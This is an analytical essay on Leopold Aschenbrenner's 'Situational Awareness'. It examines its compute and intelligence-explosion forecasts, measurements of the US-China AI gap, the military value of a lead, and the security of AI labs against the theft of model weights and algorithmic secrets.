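# Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" on the American lead over China and the security of AI labs

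## The essay series and its argument in outline

*Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead* is a 165-page series of essays on the future of artificial intelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published it online in June 2024. He predicts that AI systems may be able to replace AI researchers by 2027 and that far more capable systems will follow soon after. He also argues that the United States could lose its lead to China because American AI companies guard their work badly. He concludes that the US government will, and should, end up running the development of the most powerful systems.

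Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher...*, reports that investors and national security officials passed the series around. An AI governance expert told Goldman that the ideas were already common wisdom inside the leading labs and that Aschenbrenner's achievement was to package them. Some researchers who worry about AI as a danger to humanity disliked the series because they thought he had turned their case for caution into a sales pitch.

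### Aschenbrenner and OpenAI

Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on its Superalignment team, which was tasked with finding ways to control AI systems far smarter than people. The usual training methods depend on humans judging a model's answers, so they may fail once humans can no longer follow what the model is doing.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview from around the time the series was published, he said that the "leak" was a brainstorming document on safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, which he called normal practice at the company. He maintained that the real reason was an earlier memo in which he had described OpenAI's security as "egregiously insufficient" to keep foreign actors from stealing its models and methods.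 According to Goldman, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that his security concerns "did not lead to his separation" and that the company disagreed with many of his claims. The Superalignment team dissolved within weeks of his dismissal, after both of its leaders left.

### Counting orders of magnitude

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights. Producing the weights takes a large data center and months of work, but anyone who copies the file has the model without needing either. Labs also hold algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods that make training more efficient or make new capabilities possible.

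Aschenbrenner measures progress in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, two are a factor of 100, and half of one is a factor of about three. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of the series, he uses the unit to merge two trends into a single quantity, effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computing power, effective compute has grown tenfold although nobody has bought a chip. Because the two factors multiply, their orders of magnitude add:

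log₁₀(effective compute) = log₁₀(computing power) + log₁₀(algorithmic efficiency)

Aschenbrenner estimates that physical compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, so effective compute grows about tenfold a year. For physical compute, he relies on estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Epoch estimates that training OpenAI's language model GPT-2 (2019) took about 4 × 10²¹ operations, and that training GPT-4 (2023) took between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵. Most of this growth came from higher spending. Moore's law, the steady improvement of chips, gave only 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude per decade even in its heyday.

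The best data on algorithmic progress come from image recognition, where the computing power needed for a given score on ImageNet, a standard test, fell by about half an order of magnitude a year between 2012 and 2021. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, with wider error bars. The leading labs have stopped publishing their algorithmic gains, so this half of the baseline is less certain than the other.

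| Orders of magnitude gained | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019–2023) | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | about 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess 5 |

Aschenbrenner's best guess is a gain of five orders of magnitude from GPT-4 to the end of 2027. He describes this period as four years, which would yield only four orders of magnitude at the baseline rate, but it is closer to five years, so his guess roughly matches the trend. As an illustration, he says that if GPT-4 took three months to train, a leading lab in 2027 could train an equivalent model in a minute.

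Aschenbrenner uses an analogy to estimate what a model with 100,000 times the effective compute can do, because this can't be calculated from the compute figures alone. In his analogy, GPT-2 had roughly the abilities of a preschooler and GPT-4 those of a smart high-school student, so another jump of the same size should lead to something like an expert with a doctorate. He calls such comparisons "difficult and flawed", but much of his argument depends on this one.

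He adds a third source of progress, "unhobbling", which he does not try to fit on the scale. It means removing obvious handicaps, for instance by letting a model reason step by step, use tools or work on a problem for days. On one set of tasks from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, the GPT-4 base model succeeded 5% of the time, the released version 20%, and a version with later training and better tools nearly 40%. He expects these gains to turn a chatbot into something like a remote colleague.

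Aschenbrenner gives the forecast large error bars and says the main threat to it is that labs were running out of text. Meta's Llama 3 had trained on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while a standard copy of much of the internet holds about 30 trillion after a simple removal of duplicates. Training on the same text again helps only up to a point. He saw "a very real chance things stall out", though he expected the labs to find a way around the shortage. Two months after the series was published, Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the case for AGI by 2027 rests on assumptions that need much more scrutiny.

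### The intelligence explosion

Aschenbrenner defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system that can fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. In places he extends the claim to nearly all work that people can do remotely, but his argument depends only on the narrower version. He grants that robotics may lag and that hospitals may refuse to adopt the technology, but the next step in his argument would still follow.

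That step is the intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability once AI systems do the research that improves AI. An automated researcher is software, so a lab can run as many copies as its chips allow, and Aschenbrenner envisions millions. The copies would look for better algorithms, which require no new factories or power stations. Their discoveries would make the next models more capable, and those models would do better research. He thinks it very plausible that this would compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. At 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, a decade of progress is five orders of magnitude. By his count, that is about the total gain from GPT-2 to GPT-4, including the gain from hardware, but this time it would start from a system as good as a professional researcher. Superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than the best humans across nearly all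 intellectual work, would arrive by the end of that year.

The weak spot in the argument is that researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a million automated researchers in the same data centers may spend their time waiting for chips. Aschenbrenner has since put figures on the problem, in a letter of November 24, 2026 to investors in the hedge fund he now runs. According to 晓静 (2026), in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, a detailed summary from the technology desk of the Chinese company Tencent, he concedes that AI researchers may write 50 times as much code as before but run only about twice as many experiments. Some of the work also still needs human judgment.

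Even so, he estimates in the letter that algorithms now improve two to three times as fast as they used to, and AI as a whole 1.5 to 2 times as fast. METR arrived at a similar figure using internal data from the AI company Anthropic. By October 2026, the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier pace, and AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speedup. So the feedback loop exists, at least at one company. But the essay's argument requires a speedup of ten times or more, and a doubling is compatible both with a loop that is just starting and with one that a shortage of chips will soon limit.

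### The argument in seven premises

In the later chapters of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner turns this forecast into a matter of national security. The whole argument runs as follows.

1. It is plausible that by 2027 AI systems will be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. (Forecast)
2. Those systems will automate AI research. (Forecast)
3. Superintelligence will follow quickly. (Forecast)
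4. Whoever leads at that point will gain a decisive military advantage, even over a rival with nuclear weapons. (Forecast)
5. China can compete, by building data centers and power plants faster than the United States and above all by stealing algorithmic secrets or model weights. (Forecast)
6. Private labs cannot stop that theft on their own. (A judgment about the labs of 2024, which he extends into a forecast)
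7. The US government will therefore take charge of building superintelligence, in an effort that he calls The Project (forecast), and it must do so (recommendation).

Almost all of this argument is prediction. Someone could accept every prediction and still reject the "must" at the end, which also depends on the value judgment that superintelligence would be worse in the hands of the Chinese Communist Party than under Washington's control. Aschenbrenner defends this judgment at length. He fears that a dictator with obedient robotic police could make his rule permanent, and he argues that only a comfortable American lead would leave time to make the technology safe.

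Some premises also matter more to the argument than others. If AGI arrived in 2031 instead of 2027, the later steps would still hold, and the labs would have four more years to improve their security. If the passage from AGI to superintelligence took ten years, a lead of a few months would matter little, and the argument would lose much of its urgency. If labs could protect themselves, China would have to rely on its own research and construction, and the case for a government takeover would lose its main support, though Aschenbrenner would still not want private companies to command a weapon of this kind.

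### The fund and the letter of November 2026

Aschenbrenner's hedge fund, Situational Awareness, launched in 2024 and invests in companies he expects to gain from AI. After two years of extraordinary returns, it nearly failed in July 2026, when its assets fell from $45 billion to around $10 billion, as Son (2026) reports in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*. The fund had to sell its leveraged holdings to a competitor, Citadel, at a discount after chip stocks dropped and lenders demanded cash. Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, reports that the fund lost 67% in July and 65% over the quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year through September.

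The gains and the crash are both weak evidence about the seven premises. Bad timing can ruin an investor who has borrowed heavily, even if he is right about the technology, and a rising chip stock is no evidence about Chinese espionage. Readers may still want to consider Aschenbrenner's financial interest in AI companies. The fund's largest private investment is Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and a spokesperson told Goldman in 2025 that Aschenbrenner keeps almost all of his net worth in the fund.

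The 167-page letter uses the same method as the 2024 essay. According to *“AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷* (凤凰网, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site ifeng, Aschenbrenner again estimates that effective compute has grown tenfold a year over the past few years, with hardware and algorithms each contributing about a factor of three. He expects Claude to automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% of it by November, and superintelligence to arrive in 2028. The essay had predicted human-level AI in 2027 and superintelligence in 2030, according to Cassidy (2026) in *What Does the Humbling of Leopold Aschenbrenner Mean for the A.I. Bubble?*. His date for human-level AI is therefore unchanged, while superintelligence is now expected two years earlier.

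The new dates are uncertain. Aschenbrenner notes in the letter that the curve behind the Claude forecast is an assumption, not a fit to data. He expects 2027 to bring about three years' worth of progress at the 2024 pace, with a range of two to six. That is well short of a decade of progress in one year, so the steepest part of the intelligence explosion would have to fall in 2028. The Economist's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* (2026) treats the letter as a measure of how far Silicon Valley and Wall Street have diverged.

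Two of the letter's claims about companies also bear on the rivalry with China. As 晓静 reports, Aschenbrenner thinks technical progress may widen the gap between the leading labs and their pursuers. He also thinks AI could redesign chipmaking and so erode the advantage of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China cannot buy the best of those machines. If he is right about ASML, one of China's main obstacles may not last, unless only the country with the strongest AI can do the redesigning.

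A New Yorker profile from the same month, *After a Record Loss, Leopold Aschenbrenner Is Still Betting Everything on A.I.* (Witt, 2026), quotes Aschenbrenner as expecting 2027 to be the last year that still feels "a little normal". In a passage that Varun (2026) reproduces in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, Witt lists several of his 2024 predictions that have since come true, including that Chinese spies would target AI companies. The argument for The Project also requires that the spies succeed in stealing model weights and that China have the chips to run the stolen models.

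## The American lead and why a few months could be decisive

In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought Americans were complacent about Chinese AI, though the models of the time gave them some reason to be. According to *Situational Awareness*, the best Chinese language models were at most comparable to those of second-tier American labs. The Chinese model Yi-Large reached GPT-4's level on a public leaderboard more than a year after OpenAI released GPT-4. An earlier model in the same family used essentially the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2, with a few lines of code changed.

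### Chips and electricity

Aschenbrenner still expected China to be able to compete, partly because of the chips it could make. By 2024, China could make 7-nanometer chips without ASML's best machines. He argues that this older generation is good enough, since Nvidia's A100, which many earlier AI systems used, was also a 7-nanometer chip. Huawei's Ascend 910B performed about as well as an A100 and cost about $17,000. Nvidia's newer H100 was roughly three times as good and cost $20,000 to $25,000, so a Chinese buyer paid two to three times as much for the same performance.

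He thinks a determined state could bear that cost. Nvidia's profit margin is so large that fabricating the processor accounts for less than 5% of what it charges for a chip, and less than 20% even with memory and packaging included. Inefficient factories would therefore raise the price of a whole data center by much less than they raise the cost of making a chip. But he calls the number of chips China could produce a critical open question.

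Aschenbrenner expected electricity to be a tighter limit than chips for the largest data centers. A trillion-dollar cluster would need about 100 gigawatts. Over the previous decade, China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total, while American capacity barely grew.

Chinese labs have trained their models with far less computing power than American ones. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released in November 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. That is a fifth of its estimate for GPT-4, a model from early 2023, and about a sixteenth of its much rougher estimate for GPT-5. On this measure China was more than two years behind. Yet Kimi K2 Thinking is far more capable than GPT-4, so better methods must have made up for the missing chips, with some help from distillation (training a model on another's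 outputs). *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, November 2026) still listed export controls and immature Chinese chip technology among the reasons China's labs might fall further behind.

### Measuring the gap

Chinese models are months behind American ones in capability. Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has been American, and up to December 2025 Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months (range four to 14). For early 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone may download and which mostly come from China, were four months behind the best closed ones. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, puts China three to 12 months behind in a report that Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026) presents in Chinese translation. Ahmed puts the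 lag at up to nine months.

Some of this variation comes from release dates. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that labs release models at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, scored 144.6 on Epoch's index in December 2025. Its lag is eight months if measured from the nearest leading model above it, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025), and nearly twelve if measured from the nearest one below, OpenAI's o1 (December 2024).

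Fitting a trend line avoids that choice. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the eight-point gap between open and closed models in early 2026 would amount to seven months, but Epoch measured a lag of only four, probably because the top score was rising faster than 14 points a year by then.

Press reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. Stanford's AI Index found a difference of 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, measured 6% in June 2026 and called it a record low, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the figure at about 3%. These percentages compare test scores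 at one moment. Converting them to months requires knowing how fast scores rise, and they tend to shrink as both countries' models approach the maximum score on a test.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of a DeepSeek model, which prompted an online discussion titled *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*. One participant thought DeepSeek had tuned its model to public tests, because the model did worse on tasks that outsiders had not seen. The participant also noted a less charitable reading, that American models do best on tests that only the American government can run.

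The measured size of the American lead can depend heavily on the test, as it does for Moonshot's next large model, Kimi K3. In July 2026 analysts were talking about a gap of weeks, as Shen (2026) reports in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*. Three days later CAISI and its British counterpart released NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of its tests measures whether a model can build a working attack from a known software flaw. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

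Comparisons of released models also leave out the models that labs have not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the analyst Peter Wildeford as saying that American companies have internal models more powerful than their public ones. If so, the American lead is larger than a comparison of released models would show, unless Chinese labs' internal models are just as far ahead of their public ones.

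### What two months are worth

A lead in months has no fixed value, because it depends on how fast the leader is moving. If algorithms improve by *r* orders of magnitude a year and a rival follows the same path *L* years behind, the leader's algorithms are more efficient by a factor of

10^(*r* × *L*)

At the essay's baseline of 0.5 orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress a year, a two-month lead amounts to a factor of about 1.2, which a rival could make up for with 20% more chips. If an intelligence explosion compressed a decade of that progress into one year, the rate would be five orders of magnitude a year. The same lead would then amount to a factor of about 6.8, which would take 20 months to gain at the baseline rate.

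| Pace compared with before | Two-month lead | Seven-month lead | Two-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 2 months | 7 months | 2 years |
| 1.9 times | about 4 months | about 13 months | almost 4 years |
| 10 times | 20 months | almost 6 years | 20 years |

*Each lead expressed as the time that the same progress took at the earlier pace.*

A rival's lag in months can therefore stay fixed while the gap in capability widens. Suppose a rival reaches each level seven months late. When the frontier rises by 14 index points a year, the rival is about eight points behind. At 28 points a year, the same seven-month lag puts it about 16 points behind.

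If American labs sped up, Chinese labs would have to speed up too just to keep their lag constant. If American labs moved at 1.9 times the old pace and Chinese labs did not accelerate, a lag of seven months would grow to about nine and a half within a year. The gap in capability would grow much more, from seven months of progress at the old pace to almost 18.

### Whether progress is speeding up

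The factor of 1.9 comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. They compared the company's progress since October 2025 with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025, using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index.

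The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so two months could equal three to five and a half. Other ways of analyzing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may reveal little about messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check why METR credits AI with about 80% of the speedup.

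*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, interprets the chart differently. It fits the scores with a single jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. This matters for the lead because a jump widens the gap only once, while faster progress keeps widening it.

AI progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Those models improved two to three times as fast as others. China can copy this kind of advance, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model in January 2025.

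A doubling is still far from the tenfold speedup in the essay, and the shortage of chips for experiments is the main reason to doubt that the rest will follow. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows what the shortage implies. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Computing power keeps growing at its own rate, so to double overall progress the algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra then assumes that labor and experiments matter equally:

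speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labor × computing power for experiments)

Doubling or tripling the speed with the same chips takes four to nine times the labor. Cotra puts the current figure nearer ten times, because the easiest discoveries are made first. Her estimate is close to the twelvefold boost Anthropic's staff informally report.

By the same formula, a tenfold speedup would take at least 100 times the labor, which millions of automated researchers could supply. But the formula assumes that extra labor can always make up for missing experiments, which skeptics dispute. 晓静 reports that Aschenbrenner, in his letter of November 2026, expects the shortage to slow the loop but not stop it. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

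### From a technical lead to a military one

*Situational Awareness* uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate the military value of a technological lead. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in, and attacking a dug-in army normally takes three to five times the defender's numbers. The American-led coalition had no such advantage in numbers but still won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in guided weapons, stealth and sensors.

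Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, 20 to 30 years of progress would take two or three, which is why he thinks a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's 20-to-30-year lead in the Gulf War. But a two-month lead would then equal only about 20 months of ordinary military progress, which would not have decided that war.

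Aschenbrenner needs a different argument for a lead of months, and he makes it much more cautiously. He says a lead of a couple of years would mean "complete dominance", but he calls it only "plausible" that a lead of months could be decisive, and only if the intelligence explosion is rapid. A few months could then separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. The first superhuman systems might be decisive even before anyone had deployed them widely, for instance by hacking a rival's forces into paralysis.

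Aschenbrenner thinks even nuclear weapons would probably not protect the side that is behind. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, and millions of mouse-sized drones could then sabotage them. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile that remained.

Such an attack has to work almost perfectly the first time, because a handful of surviving warheads could destroy the attacker's largest cities and no government can rehearse it under real conditions. The threatened state can also respond while the leading state is still preparing, by adding warheads, dispersing its launchers or ordering its forces to fire on warning of an attack. Building factories for the drones and interceptors would also take longer than copying software. This part of the argument fits a lead of years much better than one of months.

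Armed forces are also slow to adopt new technology. The 1991 coalition fought with weapons it had already bought and trained with. According to Huxiu, CNAS judges that Chinese models can already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that high energy use and slow responses have kept them from wide deployment. If an army takes two years to put a new system into service, a rival two months behind in the laboratory may have caught up with that system long before it reaches the field.

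Aschenbrenner accepts that there are "many frictions that could slow things down", but replies that a decisive advantage doesn't require "godlike advances", since the coalition's technology in the Gulf War wasn't godlike. The reply is strongest for hacking, which needs little new hardware and where Kimi K3 was far behind. It is weak for nuclear disarmament, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War is no guide to a war against a country that has them.

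### The lead as a safety margin

Aschenbrenner expects that controlling superhuman systems will raise new technical problems during the intelligence explosion. The developers may then need to pause for six months, or to shift a large share of their chips to safety research. A country with a two-year lead could pause and still be 18 months ahead, but one with a two-month lead would fall behind, so he expects it to keep racing whatever the danger. If the lead is seven months, which is Epoch's average, a six-month pause would use up almost all of it.

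This calculation assumes that China keeps advancing while the United States waits. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that the important measure is the size of the gap during an American slowdown. It distinguishes the progress China makes with its own chips, talent and data from the progress it derives from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models. If a large share is derived from the United States, a pause would slow China too, and the American lead would shrink by less than the length of the pause. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models.

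Competition among American labs is a further difficulty, which the essay's comparison of two countries hides. A company can be seven months ahead of every Chinese lab but only weeks ahead of its nearest American competitor. It would then have little reason to pause alone, however large the national lead. To use that lead for safety, the American labs would have to slow down together.

### Kannegieter's doubts about the timeline

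All of this matters less if the intelligence explosion is decades away. Kannegieter argued in 2024 that language models could not reason about unfamiliar problems and that nobody knew how to stop them from making things up. Aschenbrenner mentions the second problem once in 165 pages, but a research system that made up even a few results and then built on them would soon be useless. Kannegieter also cited a survey of AI researchers that estimated a 50% chance of automating work such as AI research by 2060.

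Much of the technical evidence is now out of date. Kannegieter pointed to ARC, a set of abstract puzzles on which the best model scored 43% in July 2024 and people averaged 84%. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% when run with a great deal of computing power. The METR assessment also makes it hard to argue that unreliable models cannot speed up research, at least where their work is easy to check.

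The argument about policy has held up better. Leaders who believe that the next few years will decide an existential contest can justify almost anything. Kannegieter compares this with the domino theory, which helped draw the United States into the Vietnam War. Nationalizing the labs or shutting out foreign researchers might make sense if AGI were three years away, but if it were thirteen years away, those measures could stifle the research and cooperation needed to make it safe.

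### Whether China is racing

*How did Leopold do?* (Harris, March 2026) reviews the essay's predictions. Harris had Claude check them against the evidence and used Google's Gemini to criticize the results, so the verdicts deserve some caution. The review finds that infrastructure investment and gains in algorithmic efficiency were ahead of the predictions, while revenue and the government's response were behind. On China, it finds that Aschenbrenner was right about 7-nanometer chips and electricity but failed to foresee that Chinese labs would innovate independently and that open models would thrive near the frontier.

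Readers of the review questioned whether there was a race at all. One commenter, huw, thought China had no frontier labs, only labs that distilled other people's models, and argued that cheap copying could make an arms race unnecessary. Another thought Chinese companies had become much more competitive but found little sign of a national push toward AGI. Chinese spending on AI was a tiny fraction of American spending, and Beijing was discouraging imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to help Huawei. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power within a few years would have little reason to discourage imports of good chips.

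Later evidence shows a more active Chinese state, though not necessarily one pursuing superintelligence. The House Homeland Security Committee describes China's release of open-weight models as a deliberate strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. The aim could be to win customers rather than to build superintelligence. By contrast, the Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) describes both the United States and China as racing to build more powerful models even as they voice concern about them.

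Aschenbrenner anticipated this objection. He called the Chinese AI of 2024 a "prelude" and expected an all-out effort only once the Communist Party "wakes up to AGI". He noted that Google looked far behind OpenAI when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 but was a serious competitor a year and a half later. This reply is hard to test, because a passive China fits the forecast as well as an active one, at least until AGI is close. If Beijing has not yet made its full effort, the current gap is a poor guide to how quickly China could catch up, but the United States also has more time for caution now than it would have in the race Aschenbrenner describes.

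## Stolen model weights and algorithmic secrets

In the security chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner predicts that within 12 to 24 months American labs will "leak key AGI breakthroughs to the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party, and give away their lead. A spy could steal the weights of a finished model or the secret methods for making one, and the two become valuable at different times.

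### Weights and recipes

A copy of GPT-4's weights would have helped China little in 2024, because the weights alone don't show how to build a better model. But once a model can do AI research, a country that was years behind could run copies of the stolen model as researchers and start its own intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner says this scenario worries him most, and that "any lead the US had would vanish".

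The thief would still need chips. The formula Cotra uses treats labor and experiments as equally important. Under that formula, a thief with a tenth of the chips could run a tenth as many automated researchers and experiments, so its algorithms would improve at about a tenth of the speed. The American lead would disappear on the day of the theft and then start to grow again. Aschenbrenner answers that China may build data centers faster than the United States and take fewer precautions.

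Algorithmic secrets matter earlier than model weights, because the labs are already discovering the methods they will use to build AGI. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND Corporation report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), counts training methods, techniques for improving a model after training and ways of running it more cheaply among these secrets. Some take tens of thousands of lines of code, while others can be explained in a few sentences of conversation. Although a thief can use a stolen model immediately, stealing a method can improve every model they train afterwards.

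### What a leak is worth

Aschenbrenner compares leaks with the export controls on Nvidia's chips, which he thinks may triple the cost of computing power for Chinese labs. At his baseline of half an order of magnitude a year, one year of algorithmic progress is worth 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times as much computing power. RAND's figure is similar, with the computing power needed for a given performance halving about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, a year. Leaking a year of discoveries therefore roughly cancels the effect of the export controls. Two years of discoveries are worth a factor of 10 and four years a factor of 100, which is the range he gives for the value of the secrets that American labs could keep.

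But stealing a secret helps a rival only until it would have discovered the secret independently. If Chinese labs would find the same methods seven months later, stealing them is worth a factor of about two at the baseline rate. The range of 10 to 100 assumes that American labs would otherwise be two to four years ahead in methods. Aschenbrenner expected them to be years ahead, but the record of Chinese labs since then makes this harder to believe. His estimate looks more plausible if progress accelerates. At ten times the baseline rate, seven months of discoveries would be worth a factor of about 800.

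Aschenbrenner calls the protection of secrets "a much bigger deal" than export controls. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the rivalry with China, instead treats chips as the most important ingredient and argues that better algorithms multiply computing power but cannot replace it. Finding better algorithms also takes computing power, for experiments. If algorithms and computing power multiply each other's effects, as both sides assume, a government that wants to preserve the lead has reason to protect both.

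### RAND's security levels

The usual standard for lab security comes from a 2024 RAND report on model weights by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The report identifies 38 kinds of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report also defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later worked out what each level would require to protect algorithmic secrets rather than weights.

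| Level | Attackers it should stop | What protecting secrets at this level takes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic security |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | Good industry practice, informal need-to-know rules |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Formal classification, an insider-threat program, divided networks |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Encrypted barriers between research areas, so that no insider can reach everything |
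| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable agencies | Isolated networks, no remote work, travel limits, possibly living quarters on site |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares an attack of the last kind to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It is the draft standard of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that includes security staff from several labs.

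Google DeepMind's 2024 safety framework used a security scale from 0 to 4, and the company acknowledged that it was at 0. Aschenbrenner interpreted the scale to mean that a lab needed about 1.5 to stop well-resourced terrorists or criminals, 3 to stop North Korea, and 4 to have any chance against the most capable states. He thought DeepMind probably had the best security of any lab.

Aschenbrenner wants the labs to start by copying secretive trading firms. Their employees could give away a firm's whole advantage in an hour's conversation, yet the firms keep their secrets. Against a determined state he wants much more:

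- data centers with no connection to outside networks, guarded like military bases, including those that only run finished models
- vetted staff who work in secure rooms and know only their own part of the research
- approval from several people before any code runs
- constant test attacks by the National Security Agency or a similar body

He thinks labs could manage the early steps alone but would need the government for the rest.

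Model weights are easier to protect than algorithmic secrets because the files are so large. Under the draft SL5 standard, weights would be kept in sealed sections of the network with a physical cap on outgoing data. If a model took up one terabyte and the cap were one megabit a second, copying it out would take about 93 days. A page of code would take a fraction of a second, and a cap can't stop researchers from sharing what they remember. Aschenbrenner still thinks secrets can be protected, because perhaps only dozens of people at a lab need to know the details of any one breakthrough.

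### Where the labs stand in 2026

Labs don't publish their security level, so outside estimates are informed guesses, but they suggest slow improvement. In February 2024, the director of Palisade Research, who had worked on security at Anthropic, guessed in the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), the task force's co-leader, put most of them at the end of SL2 or moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much lower. By 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* judged the leading companies to be at roughly SL3, which is enough against criminal syndicates but not against states.

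In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, from April 2026, the company set itself a "Security Level 2+" standard for misuse risks, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to RAND's Security Level 2. OpenAI promises extra security for its most dangerous models even if it only uses them internally, but *Closing the AI Security Gap* found the details vague or missing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* adds that the companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and truly independent audits.

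Anthropic has published the most about its plans. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a goal of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". In May 2026, the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, but had put little effort into the matching physical security. It planned to move some systems that run models into isolated environments soon.

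Aschenbrenner warned that labs might have to choose between pressing ahead with weights they could not protect and waiting for security to catch up. On the companies' own schedules, that choice could come next year. Anthropic thinks its models could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It aims to harden its systems broadly by July 2027, and the SL5 Task Force hopes to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029.

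### Whether stolen recipes would work

In a footnote, Aschenbrenner argues that Chinese labs could use a stolen recipe even though much of the skill in managing large training runs is tacit. These runs are delicate, and engineers learn to manage them through practice that they can't easily put in writing. He thinks Chinese labs already have the engineering skill needed for any large run. The recipe, which includes things like a model's architecture, is a separate layer that someone could explain in a one-hour call. He expects the labs' existing skills to carry over because a new recipe usually changes only a few discrete things.

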